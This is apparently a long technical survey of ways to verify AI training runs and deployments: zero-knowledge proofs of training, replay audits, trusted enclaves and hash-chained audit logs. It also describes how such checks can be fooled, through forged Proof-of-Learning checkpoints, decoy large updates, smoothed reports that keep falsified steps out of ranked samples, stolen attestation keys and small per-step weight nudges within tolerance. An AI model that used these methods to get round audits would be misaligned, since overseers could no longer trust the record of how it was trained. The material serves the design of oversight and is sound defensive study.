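A training run is a chain of states. Besides the weights *W*, the state includes whatever the optimizer has to remember. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The plain rule *W*′ = *W* − η∇*L* remembers nothing, but developers of language models usually use AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight, *m* for the gradient and *v* for its square. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule in full. A step computes the gradient *g* of the loss on a batch *B*, and then

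- *m*′ = β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*
- *v*′ = β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²
- *W*′ = *W* − η·*m̂*/(√*v̂* + ε) − ηλ*W*

Here *m̂* and *v̂* are *m*′ and *v*′ scaled up to correct for starting at zero, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ sets how quickly the weights shrink. The scaling depends on the step number *t*, as does η in most runs, so the full state is (*W*, *m*, *v*, *t*).

One compliance predicate can cover the whole run. Each message has the form (*p*, *c*, *t*, *h*), where *p* is the hash of a training program, *c* is the Merkle root of the dataset, and *h* = H(H(*W*) ‖ H(*m*) ‖ H(*v*)). The training program specifies the architecture, the loss, the optimizer's settings and a random seed *q*. The local input consists of *W*, *m*, *v* and the batch *B*, which all stay private. If the incoming message is (*p*, *c*, *t*, *h*), the predicate accepts (*p*, *c*, *t* + 1, *h*′) when:

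- *W*, *m* and *v* match *h*.
- The records in *B* are the ones that the program's sampling rule selects for *q* and *t*, and a Merkle path links each record to *c*.
- *g* is the gradient of the loss at *W* on *B*.
- *W*′, *m*′ and *v*′ follow from AdamW with the program's settings, and they match *h*′.

A separate case accepts a starting message if *t* = 0, *m* and *v* are zero, and *W* is the starting model that the program specifies. After *T* steps, the company publishes (*p*, *c*, *T*, *h*) with one proof. It can also reveal the three inner hashes, so anyone who has the weights can hash them and compare the result with H(*W*).

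The hash has to cover *m* and *v* because they affect the next step. For example, the model *y* = *wx* might start with *w* = 2 and train on a single example, where *x* = 3 and the correct answer is 9. With η = 0.01, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and λ = 0, AdamW moves *w* to 2.01 and then to 2.02. After the first step, the true value of *m* is −1.8. If the company could claim 18 instead, the second step would move *w* to about 1.97, even though the data, the gradient and the update rule were correct.

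Incrementally verifiable computation suits this problem well because a single prover applies the same predicate at every step and needs only the latest state to continue. The developer can train until the loss stops improving without fixing *T* in advance, and every intermediate model has its own proof. The usual security proofs cover only short chains, so for a run of 100,000 steps the prover would have to merge the step proofs in a tree, which needs only 17 levels, or use an argument with a straightline extractor.

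### What training adds to the proof

The backward pass roughly triples the matrix arithmetic. For each product *Y* = *XW* that a layer computes, the trainer also has to compute *GW*ᵀ to pass back to the previous layer and *X*ᵀ*G* to update the weights, where *G* is the gradient with respect to *Y*. The proof also has to cover the derivatives of softmax and the activation functions.

The backward pass reuses the intermediate values of the forward pass, so the prover has to account for all of those values and the gradients. Xia and colleagues note that proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The proof fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

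Full training changes every weight at every step, so the prover needs a new commitment each time. AdamW adds two more numbers per weight, and its updates use square roots and divisions.

Training also needs more precise arithmetic than inference. If a model stores its weights in units of 1/64, an update of 0.001 rounds to zero and the weight does not change. Akgül and colleagues recommend 12 to 16 binary digits after the point, and say that larger models may need 20 for AdamW to remain stable.

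The order of the data also affects the trained model. Suppose the model *y* = *wx* starts at *w* = 2 and learns by plain gradient descent from two examples, (3, 9) and (1, 1), with a step size of 0.01. Then *w* ends at 2.156 if (3, 9) comes first and at 2.164 if (1, 1) comes first. A company free to choose the order could try many and keep the result it liked best. Fixing the random seed in advance prevents this within a run, but the company could still try several runs with different seeds.

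### Kaizen

Garg and co-authors formulated the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training in 2023 and tested it on logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with about a thousand weights. The same year, zkDL, a system for neural networks, took less than a minute to prove each training step of a 16-layer network, and each proof was under 20 kilobytes.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, in which the prover makes a sum-check proof for each step of gradient descent and combines it recursively with the proof of all earlier steps. The prover also merges the polynomial commitments from different steps, because checking each one inside the recursive proof would take too much work. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that Kaizen's prover is 43 times faster than one using generic recursive proofs and reduces memory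 use by a factor of at least 224.

Kaizen's developers tested it on a version of VGG-11, an image classifier, with 10 million weights and batches of 16 images. In the preprint, proving one training step took 22 minutes, and the proof was 1.36 megabytes long and took 103 milliseconds to check. *zkLLMPoT* quotes figures from the later published version: 882 seconds per step plus 218 seconds for commitments, a 1.63-megabyte proof, and 130 milliseconds to check it. A GPU can perform the training step itself in well under a second.

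Kaizen showed that a customer can check an entire training run in about a tenth of a second. But the prover needs about 15 minutes to prove training on 16 small images, and language models are a thousand times larger than the image classifier Kaizen was tested on.

### Proofs of fine-tuning

Later systems reduced the problem by proving only fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model. They use LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product *BA* is added to *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin side is 8, *A* and *B* together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. This shrinks the optimizer's state, and the prover can commit to the frozen weights once for the whole run. The forward and backward passes still go through the entire model, so the prover has to cover most of that arithmetic.

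Verifiable Fine-Tuning (Akgül et al.) closely follows the predicate above. Each leaf of the dataset's Merkle tree contains a hash of a training example together with its source, licence and preprocessing. A public registry can record the commitments to the data, the starting model and the training program before training starts. The trainer can draw batches using a public seed, which lets anyone recompute which records each step used. Alternatively, the trainer can keep the selection private and prove in zero knowledge that every record belongs to the dataset. In that case, the trainer must also prove that the selection followed the sampling rule, because a proof of membership alone would still let the trainer pick favourable records.

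The system can also enforce quotas. Suppose each record has a label for its language and the program allows at most 10,000 French records per pass through the data. The prover keeps a committed count for each label and proves that no count exceeds its limit. The proofs don't check whether the labels are correct, so they will still pass if the trainer labels a pirated book as openly licensed.

Akgül and colleagues report that proving each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for text of 2,048 tokens. The prover merges the step proofs in a tree to produce a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes under 200 milliseconds to check. Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, rises 2–3% in the fine-tuned models. The proving times are hard to compare with those of other systems because Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported.

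Because the proof uses approximations, the predicate also accepts any new weight within a small tolerance of the exact value. With 16 binary digits after the point, the smallest unit is about 0.000015, so a trainer who added one unit to the same weight at each of 10,000 steps would move it by 0.15. It is unclear whether this could change a model's behaviour in a useful way, but the proof would not rule it out. The paper also defines the hash of the state once as a hash of the current weights and once as a hash of the previous hash and the latest update. Only the first lets a customer check a downloaded model directly.

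VeriLoRA, which Liao and colleagues first called zkLoRA and published at the NDSS security conference in 2026, proves single fine-tuning steps of models with 3 to 13 billion weights. It extends the sum-checks and lookup tables used for inference to the backward pass. On one A100 GPU, proving a step on a single training example takes 122 to 249 seconds and checking it takes 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. Commitments take another 156 to 554 seconds. By the published timings, an ordinary step of the 3-billion-weight model takes 0.89 seconds and its proof takes about 137 times as long. Xia and colleagues give a higher figure, describing the proof as about a thousand times slower than the step.

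Xia and colleagues also ran VeriLoRA themselves. Proving one step of a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds. Opening the commitments to the frozen weights took about 12.4 seconds regardless of text length, while opening those to the intermediate values rose from 6.7 seconds at 64 tokens to 67.7 seconds at 2,048. Checking took 14–31% as long as proving, which would be at least 46 seconds for the 327-second step, much longer than one would expect from the original figures.

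VeriLoRA produces a separate set of proofs for each step and does not merge them, so the customer's checking time grows with the number of steps. At 3.5 seconds per step, checking 100,000 steps would take about four days. The proofs cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, but the protocol does not list batch selection as something it proves. The proofs therefore show only that the arithmetic was correct on some batch. To show that the batch came from a particular dataset, a trainer would have to add Merkle paths and a sampling rule, as in Verifiable Fine-Tuning.

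### From one step to 100,000

Multiplying the measured times by 100,000 gives a rough idea of what a long run would require on the same hardware.

| System | What one step covers | Proving time per step | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 10 million weights, 16 images | 882 s | 2.8 years |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | LoRA, model size not reported, 2,048 tokens | 16.8–31.2 s | 19–36 days |
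| VeriLoRA | LoRA, 13 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | 327 s | 1.0 year |

Developers can shorten this wait by having different machines prove different steps at the same time, since all the states are known once the training run is over. A thousand GPUs could make VeriLoRA's 100,000 step proofs in about nine hours. A developer with a strong reason to prove a fine-tuning run on a modest dataset could therefore already do so.

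Training a language model from scratch is a different matter because each step processes far more text. Suppose each of the 100,000 steps uses 2,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4 million tokens. At VeriLoRA's speed the proofs would take

327 s × 2,000 × 100,000 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds

or about 2,000 GPU-years. The usual estimate for training is six operations per weight per token, which gives 3.2 × 10²² operations for a model with 13 billion weights. An A100 running at half its peak speed would need about seven years for that. The proof would thus take around 300 times as much computation as the training. The real figure would be higher, since LoRA skips most of the weight gradients. Processing many sequences together would save some work, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

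### Certifying the finished model

*zkLLMPoT* avoids the cost of proving each step by leaving the training run out of the proof. It certifies how the finished model performs on data that an auditor chooses, in the following order:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss on a text, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and sends them to the trainer.
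4. The trainer proves the value that the committed model attains on those sequences.

This order prevents the company from training M on the test questions, because it has to commit to M before it knows them. The measure can also be the difference in loss between two groups of people, or how often the model refuses harmful requests.

The proof covers only a forward pass, so the computation it requires does not depend on the number of training steps. For 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 megabytes. Committing to the weights of one of the smaller models takes 138 to 206 seconds, but the trainer has to do this only once.

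The developers calculated these times by timing each type of operation on synthetic numbers of the right dimensions, interpolating some results, and adding them up according to each model's design. The totals cover the model's main operations and do not come from running one complete proof. A serious test would also need much more than 512 tokens. At the stated speed, a thousand 512-token sequences would take about 36 hours for a 13-billion-weight model.

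Despite its title, *zkLLMPoT* cannot show how the model was trained. The same weights would pass whether they came from licensed data, stolen data or another company's model. A chain of step proofs has the opposite limitation, since it can be valid even if the model learned nothing.

| Question | Chain of step proofs | Proof about the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Did the weights come from the committed data and program? | Yes | No |
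| Did the run respect a limit on steps or on a type of data? | Yes | No |
| Does the model do well on questions chosen after training? | No | Yes |
| Did the model train on a particular record? | With an additional proof about the dataset | Only as statistical evidence |
| Did the lab also train other models? | No | No |

A company with a chain of step proofs could show that a particular record was absent from the training data by committing to the dataset in sorted order and proving that the record is missing from its place. This rules out only exact copies, and only in the proven run. If that run was fine-tuning, the record may still have been in the original model's training data. An auditor using *zkLLMPoT* can instead measure the model's loss on the record. An unusually low loss suggests that the model has memorised the record, but a model can also predict a common phrase well without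 having been trained on that document.

Some properties exist only in the training procedure. In differentially private training, the trainer limits each example's influence on the gradient and adds random noise, which bounds how much the model can reveal about any one person. A trainer without these safeguards could in principle arrive at the same weights, so no test of the finished model can prove that the trainer used them. VeriDP proves that the trainer applied the limit and the noise at each step. Xia and colleagues report that this takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example for networks with up to 11.2 million weights.

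A regulator may well need both kinds of evidence. ZKAudit, a 2024 system, combines a proof of training with later queries about the data and the model.

### A proposal for frontier models

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that a different design could work for the largest models. They estimate that it would increase the cost of training by a single-digit percentage and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. Nobody has built the system, and their figures are projections from measurements of individual parts. An earlier analysis they cite put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times.

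Most of the saving comes from proving only what an auditor asks about. Before training, the lab publishes a commitment to a private description of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, its GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step and add the hashes to a chain. Devices controlled by the auditor hash the data passing between the machines. Without this outside record, the lab could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

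The auditor later picks a step at random. The lab loads the stored weights, repeats the step on its GPUs, and passes the intermediate values to a proof program. The program checks that these values match the published hashes, then recomputes a random sample of the entries in each matrix product.

Unlike the other systems, this one would prove the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed. But the sum-check protocol doesn't work with floating-point rounding, so the program has to recompute entries one at a time, which takes an estimated 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition.

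Sampling gives a weak guarantee against rare falsifications. With 4,605 entries sampled per matrix, a lab that falsified 1% of the entries would escape detection with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. If it falsified only one entry in 10,000, it would escape 63% of the time.

Proving a training step still takes a lot of computation. For a model of 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints per step and assume that 1,024 GPUs can prove 10⁹ constraints per second. One step would then take about seven hours, and all 100,000 steps would take 82 years. Their estimate counts only 2,048 tokens, and the sums behind the weight gradients get longer as a step processes more text. Even without that extra work, proving ten steps in full would take about 0.7% as much GPU time as a training run of 10 million GPU-hours. If the lab cheated in 1% of its steps, checking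 ten at random would catch it about 10% of the time. The proposal therefore also includes challenges that cover a single intermediate result and take less computation.

The design could enforce a limit on computing power, which regulators use to decide which models need oversight. The EU's AI Act, for example, has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Each message would carry a running total, and the predicate would require

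*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + (operations in step *t*) ≤ limit

This would replace the lab's own report for the declared run, but it would not detect a second run on machines where the auditor had not installed devices.

The estimated overhead for the lab is 2–10% of the cost of training. Most of it, 1.6–8.2%, comes from making the GPUs repeat their arithmetic exactly, based on tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. Hashing would add 0.5–1.5% if someone writes faster software for it than the version tested. The estimate leaves out tensor parallelism, a common way to split one layer across several GPUs. The existing repeatable settings for tensor parallelism reduce communication bandwidth by 64–89%.

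Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems:

- Proofs: a shortcut for checking floating-point matrix products, fewer constraints per operation, and a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in floating-point arithmetic.
- Repeatable arithmetic: a faster repeatable method for the attention part of the backward pass, and exact descriptions of how different makers' chips round.
- Outside evidence: an open device that can hash network traffic at full speed, a fixed mapping from that traffic to the model's intermediate values, a way to observe traffic inside each machine, and a test that tells hardware errors from cheating.
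- Other kinds of training: models that activate only some of their weights for each token, reinforcement learning, and runs spread over several data centres.
- Tools: a converter from ordinary training code to the committed description.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors in a run of this size. An honest lab would fail a check that hit one of these errors, and a dishonest lab could blame its own changes on faulty chips. The restriction to ordinary pre-training is also a serious limitation, because many leading models activate only some of their weights for each token and developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

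They consider proving the backward pass the riskiest problem, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. They aim to prove it for a transformer with at least a million weights, with gradients that exactly match the GPU's. They write that nobody has proved a backward pass at this scale, but Kaizen did so in 2024 for 10 million weights, using integers. Nobody has yet demonstrated a proof of the floating-point version.

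## Checking by repeating the computation or trusting the hardware

Proving a fine-tuning step takes more than a hundred times as long as performing it. An auditor who is allowed to see the weights and data can more simply rerun part of the training and compare the results. Otherwise, the auditor can rely on a chip that attests to the computation.

### Replay after sealing

Suppose a lab trains M in 100,000 steps. A replay audit then works as follows:

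1. During training, the lab hashes the full state after every step and regularly saves a complete checkpoint. This includes the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the random number generator and the position in the dataset.
2. When training ends, the lab seals the record by giving the auditor a single hash that commits to all the others.
3. A random source then picks the steps to check.
4. For each chosen step, the lab hands over the nearest earlier checkpoint and the batches that followed it. The auditor compares them with the sealed hashes, reruns the training up to the chosen step, and checks that the result has the recorded hash.

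The steps to check have to be chosen at random after the seal, because a lab that knew them in advance could perform only those honestly. The choice can use a public randomness beacon such as drand, which publishes new random values at regular intervals.

Let *f* be the fraction of steps the lab altered and *s* the number of steps the auditor samples. As with the random checks on oracle answers, *s* independent samples all miss the altered steps with probability (1 − *f*)ˢ, so the chance of catching the lab is

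*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ˢ

With *f* = 1% and *s* = 100, *P* is about 63%, and 300 samples raise it to 95%. The formula does not depend on the length of the run, so 300 samples give the same *P* for a million steps as for ten thousand.

Sampling is unlikely to catch rare changes. If the lab altered one step out of 100,000, an auditor who replayed 100 random steps would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding it, and would need to replay 90,000 different steps for a 90% chance. Altering one step can be enough to cheat. The lab could replace the weights with those of another model at step 50,000 and train honestly from there, and every later step would follow correctly from the one before it.

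### Proof-of-Learning and its forgeries

A swap like this would appear as an unusually large change in the weights, so an auditor might check the largest changes first. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) used this rule in *Proof-of-Learning*, an early replay scheme for neural networks. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove that they trained it, and clients to be able to check the work of hired trainers. The trainer logs the weights every *k* steps, along with the batches and settings. The verifier repeats *k* steps from a logged checkpoint and accepts if the result is within a distance δ of the next checkpoint, which allows for small differences between hardware. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log takes at least as much work as training, since a thief would have to run gradient descent backwards from the final weights.

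A few months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described a forgery that takes less computation. The thief invents a starting point and places checkpoints along a straight line from there to the stolen weights, so close together that neighbours differ by less than δ. The thief then modifies the training examples until they produce almost no gradient. When the verifier replays a segment, the weights barely move, so the result is within δ of the next checkpoint.

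Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack needed loose settings, such as 100 steps between checkpoints and a 10% tolerance, which the verifier could tighten. But the group, which included several of the scheme's inventors, also built attacks that worked across different settings with a fraction of the computation. In one, the forger exploits the rule of checking the largest updates by including a few large, valid ones, so the verifier checks those and misses the false ones.

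Their proposed repair makes the tolerance depend on the size of the update. If *g* is the logged update and *g*′ the replayed one, the verifier accepts only if

‖*g* − *g*′‖ < α · min(‖*g*‖, ‖*g*′‖)

In the straight-line forgery, *g*′ is almost zero, so the right-hand side is almost zero too, and the check fails. Setting α = 1 stopped every attack known at the time. Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop future attacks. A proof would require a better theory of how hardware noise affects training and of whether someone who knows the final weights can find a valid path with little compute.

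Another repair, Proof-of-Training-Data, tests whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data it supposedly just trained on. The test assumes that models briefly overfit recent examples, which may not always be true. Several later systems remove the tolerance and require an exact match.

### ReplayAudit

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies exact replay to fine-tuning by a hired provider. Each step's sealed record also contains the reported loss and the size of the weight update. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these values are, then takes about 80% of the samples from the most unusual 15% of steps and the rest from all the remaining steps. The provider can report false values, but replaying a step recomputes them.

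In a test on a model with 7 billion weights, Xia and colleagues falsified three of 100 training steps. A random draw of ten steps included two of the three. The auditor's program accepted the first seven steps it checked, then rejected step 35. The provider had reported an update of size zero for that step, but replaying it gave 0.085. The audit took about 145 seconds to reach that rejection, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

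They measured how much the ranking helped on a 100-step run of a model with 1.5 billion weights. For each kind of cheating, they calculated how many samples an audit would need for at least a 90% chance of picking an altered step. They then timed complete audits of that size on an honest run.

| Kind of cheating | Samples, purely random | Samples, guided by ranking | Time, purely random | Time, guided by ranking |
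|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate multiplied by four at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s |
| Learning rate multiplied by four at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s |

The ranking reduced the time by 49% and 67% when the cheating left visible traces, but increased it by 38% for skipped updates, none of which ranked among the most unusual steps. These sample sizes also depend on knowing which steps are false, which a real auditor would not know. A provider who smoothed the reported values could keep all its false steps out of the top 15%.

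The audits also take longer than repeating such a short run would. When Xia and colleagues checked all 100 steps, their software replayed 395, because it restarts from a checkpoint for each step it checks. This took 766 seconds, or about 1.9 seconds per replayed step. At that rate, repeating the whole run once would take roughly 190 seconds, less than the 265 seconds needed to check 37 random samples. Sampling becomes worthwhile on longer runs, because a full repetition takes much longer but the auditor needs no more samples.

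Xia and colleagues also give two much larger ratios of computing time, 19.92 and 17.44, which they calculated rather than measured in timed audits. The calculation compares checking all 100 steps with checking five, and assumes a cryptographic proof for every checked step. Each proof is assumed to take 273 GPU-seconds, a figure from a pilot on a small model in which two of 17 components failed. The totals are 29,563 GPU-seconds for all 100 steps and 1,484 for five, a ratio of 19.92. Adding the training time and an assumed 1.2 seconds of processor time per check lowers the ratio to 17.44. Both ratios are large mostly because five is a twentieth of 100. The two audits also give different guarantees, since sampling five steps finds a single altered step only 5% of the time.

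Recording increased training time from 87.5 seconds to 89.0 seconds, or by 1.73%. Both runs used repeatable arithmetic, so this figure excludes the slowdown from that arithmetic, which is the provider's largest overhead. For the 7-billion-weight model, repeatable arithmetic and recording together slowed training by 13.4% on texts of 512 tokens and by 49.9% on texts of 2,048.

A low chance of detection can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. If the provider alters one of 200 steps and the auditor samples ten, the auditor has a 5% chance of picking the altered step, so the penalty must exceed 19 times the provider's gain. If the provider alters five steps, the chance of picking at least one rises to 23%, and a penalty of 3.4 times the gain is enough. Both thresholds assume that the client can collect the penalty.

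### Why GPUs give different results

Exact replay fails if an honest auditor gets different numbers from an honest lab, which can happen because GPUs do not all add floating-point numbers in the same order. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that a GPU divides a long sum among thousands of threads and then combines the partial sums. GPUs with different numbers of cores divide the sum differently, and memory delays can change which part finishes first. Software settings can make one type of GPU produce the same result every time, but they do not make two types agree. Xia and colleagues found that a GPU and a CPU disagreed on 0.04–0.2% of the entries in a matrix product. Each training step starts from the previous result, so small differences can grow until the final models give noticeably different answers.

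One remedy is to fix the order of the additions. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a library called RepOps. Different threads can compute different entries of a matrix product at the same time, but RepOps always adds the terms for each entry in order, from first to last. This slowed training of a 1-billion-weight Llama model by 67% on an A100 GPU and by 374% on the smaller T4. The 2025 version worked only on single GPUs and with 32-bit numbers.

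*OPEN-1B* (2026) extends RepOps to a whole pre-training run on a cluster. Its developers fixed the order in which machines combine their results and released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay any step on an ordinary computer and get identical bits. Matrix products ran several times slower than in standard software, partly because the model trained with 8-bit integers.

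Srivastava and colleagues instead let each GPU add in its own order. The trainer and the auditor both compute with extra precision and round after each operation, which removes most differences. They can still disagree when a value is near a rounding boundary. For example, if both round to whole numbers and the trainer gets 2.4999 where the auditor gets 2.5001, the trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3. To prevent this, the trainer records "down" and the auditor copies that choice. The trainer must not record choices for values close to a whole number. If the trainer had 2.0001 and the auditor 1.9999, both would normally round to 2, but an auditor who copied "down" would get 1. With this method, three types of GPU produced identical models. Arun and colleagues report that the log of rounding choices takes up about 18 megabytes per training step for GPT-2.

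### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If two parties run the same computation and get different results, a third party has to find out who is wrong without repeating all of it. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum solved this problem for ordinary programs, and Verde adapts their method to neural networks. In Verde, the client gives the same job to two providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee, who may be the client, settles the dispute in two phases.

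The first phase finds the step where the providers diverged. In a run of 100,000 steps with 20 logged checkpoints, the referee compares the providers' hashes and finds the first 5,000-step interval that ends with different hashes. Both providers rerun that interval with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows the dispute to 250 steps. Two more rounds reduce it to a single step. In total, each provider repeats about 5% of the run.

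The second phase finds the first operation in that step on which the providers disagree. Each provider lists the step's operations in a fixed order, with hashes of their inputs and outputs. If the two lists name different operations, the referee checks the client's description of the model. If the inputs differ, the referee traces them to the last state or operation on which both providers agreed. If only the outputs differ, the referee computes that one operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

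The client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest. Because the second provider repeats the entire run, the method also catches a single altered step, which sampling would almost certainly miss. However, the client pays for the training at least twice. If both providers collude, or rent the same faulty data centre, they will agree on a wrong result and no dispute will arise.

Srivastava and colleagues propose a version in which a client who suspects the trainer calls in an auditor afterwards. The auditor repeats the run, then the auditor and trainer compare Merkle trees of their checkpoints from the root down to find the disputed segment. This takes about 17 comparisons for 100,000 checkpoints, and a judge then needs to rerun only that segment. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

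### The objection about the whole software stack

All these methods need exact repetition, which a single component can prevent. Critics raised this problem in response to *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper on how rival states could check each other's use of AI hardware. The framework, mathematical libraries, communication between machines, compiler and data pipeline all have to behave identically. Chip vendors keep some of this code closed, and any update can break repeatability without anyone noticing. Requiring exact repetition would also burden honest developers, giving them a reason to move their work to unmonitored hardware.

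Defenders of replay answered that most inference software already gives identical results when rerun under fixed conditions. True randomness comes mainly from threads that race to update the same number. Otherwise, an auditor needs to know only the order of the additions, which reveals little about the model. Developers also have their own reason to want repeatable runs, which make training more stable. The critics accepted this argument for inference but not for training.

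*OPEN-1B* is good evidence that a complete training run can be repeatable if its developers build the software for that purpose, but it does not settle how much overhead this adds. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues projected that repeatable arithmetic would add 1.6–8.2% overhead to frontier training, whereas Xia and colleagues measured 13–50% when fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights. The workloads differ, but the lower estimate needs a test on a large cluster before anyone relies on it.

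### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a region of a processor that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Intel, AMD and Arm have such designs for general-purpose processors, and NVIDIA's H100 has one for GPUs. Remote attestation lets an outsider check what is running inside. Following the account by Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, it works in five steps:

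1. The machine's owner loads a program into the enclave, and the processor encrypts the memory it uses.
2. The processor hashes the program's initial code and configuration. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The auditor sends a nonce, a fresh random number that prevents the owner from reusing an old report.
4. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce with a secret attestation key. Certificates from the chip's maker vouch for that key.
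5. The auditor checks the signature and certificates, confirms the nonce, and compares the measurement with the hash of the approved program.

To cover a result as well, the approved program can sign a record containing hashes of the input, the model and the output before anything leaves the enclave. Bicakci proposes such a record for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. An applicant could learn that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules without seeing either, but the record would not show that the score was fair.

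The auditor has to trust the maker to certify only genuine chips, to keep no copies of the chips' keys, and to have built an enclave that isolates the program. A maker that broke this trust, perhaps under pressure from its government, could sign a report for a program that never ran in an enclave. The signature would be valid, so the auditor could not detect the fraud. This is a serious problem for an agreement between rival states.

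Outsiders can break enclaves too. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one GPU. In 2018, researchers extracted such keys from Intel's SGX enclaves with Foreshadow, a software attack that exploits how processors execute instructions ahead of time. TEE.fail, a physical attack published in 2025, used a cheap device attached to a server's memory to recover keys from newer Intel enclaves and forge attestations. Physical attacks are particularly relevant to audits because the party under audit usually owns the machine.

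Attestation is much easier to deploy than a proof, and Microsoft already offers language model inference in attested enclaves. Some designs combine attestation with replay. AFTUNE, for example, uses an enclave to recheck samples of a fine-tuning run, so the auditor does not have to see the weights. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compares full zero-knowledge proofs with sampling and enclaves. It recommends full proofs for audits done on request, where the long proving time matters less than keeping the model secret without trusting a chip maker.

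| Method | What the auditor must trust | Extra computation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | The proof system's assumptions and code | About 40–95 times the inference; over 100 times a fine-tuning step | Bad data or a bad program; undeclared runs |
| Replay of random steps | The random source and the auditor's own computer | 13–50% for repeatable arithmetic and recording in fine-tuning with 7 billion weights, plus the replayed steps | Rare altered steps; bad data; undeclared runs |
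| Full replay with a referee | At least one honest provider | At least one more complete run, plus repeatable arithmetic | Errors that all providers share; bad data; undeclared runs |
| Attestation | The chip's maker, and that nobody has extracted a key | Some slowdown, low enough for commercial inference | Forged reports; flaws in the approved program; anything outside the enclave |

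## Ledgers that record what an AI system did

Proofs, replay and attestation check particular computations. After an AI system has caused harm, investigators usually begin with simpler questions, such as which version was running and who approved it. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. The bank needs to know which model, prompt template and settings were active during the conversation, who approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. A ledger would collect this information in one place, whereas in many organisations it is spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and emails.

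### Building the log

Suppose the bank's log has four entries:

1. The risk committee approves version 3 of the chatbot.
2. An engineer puts version 3 into service.
3. A safety check flags a draft recommendation as unsuitable.
4. The chatbot sends the recommendation to the customer.

The logging software first writes each entry in a canonical form, which allows only one way to write the same content. Otherwise two programs could get different hashes for the same entry because one wrote a score as 0.5 and the other as 0.50, or because they listed the fields in a different order. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a deterministic version of CBOR, a compact data format, because it fixes the order of the fields and the encoding of numbers.

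The software then links the entries in a hash chain. It starts with *h*₀, a string of zeros, and computes

*h*ₜ = H(*h*ₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ)

The last value, here *h*₄, is the head. Suppose somebody at the bank changes entry 3 to say the safety check passed the recommendation. A verifier recomputes the chain and compares it with the stored values. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters.

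| Entry | Stored hash | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8f2a | 8f2a |
| 2 | 31c7 | 31c7 |
| 3 (altered) | e05b | 7d94 |
| 4 | a916 | 02be |

Entry 3 no longer matches its stored hash. If whoever altered the entry replaces that hash with 7d94, entry 4 fails the check instead, because its hash depends on entry 3's hash.

Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, tries to prove that nobody can feasibly find two different logs with the same head. Given two such logs, one could work back from the head and compare the hash inputs at each step, and the first difference would be a hash collision. The proof has a gap when the logs have different lengths, because the comparison can reach the shorter log's initial string of zeros without finding a difference. An attacker would then need an input that hashes to all zeros. Finding one is infeasible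 for SHA-256, but the theorem assumes only collision resistance, which does not rule it out. Numbering the entries closes the gap, because the last entries of logs with different lengths then always differ.

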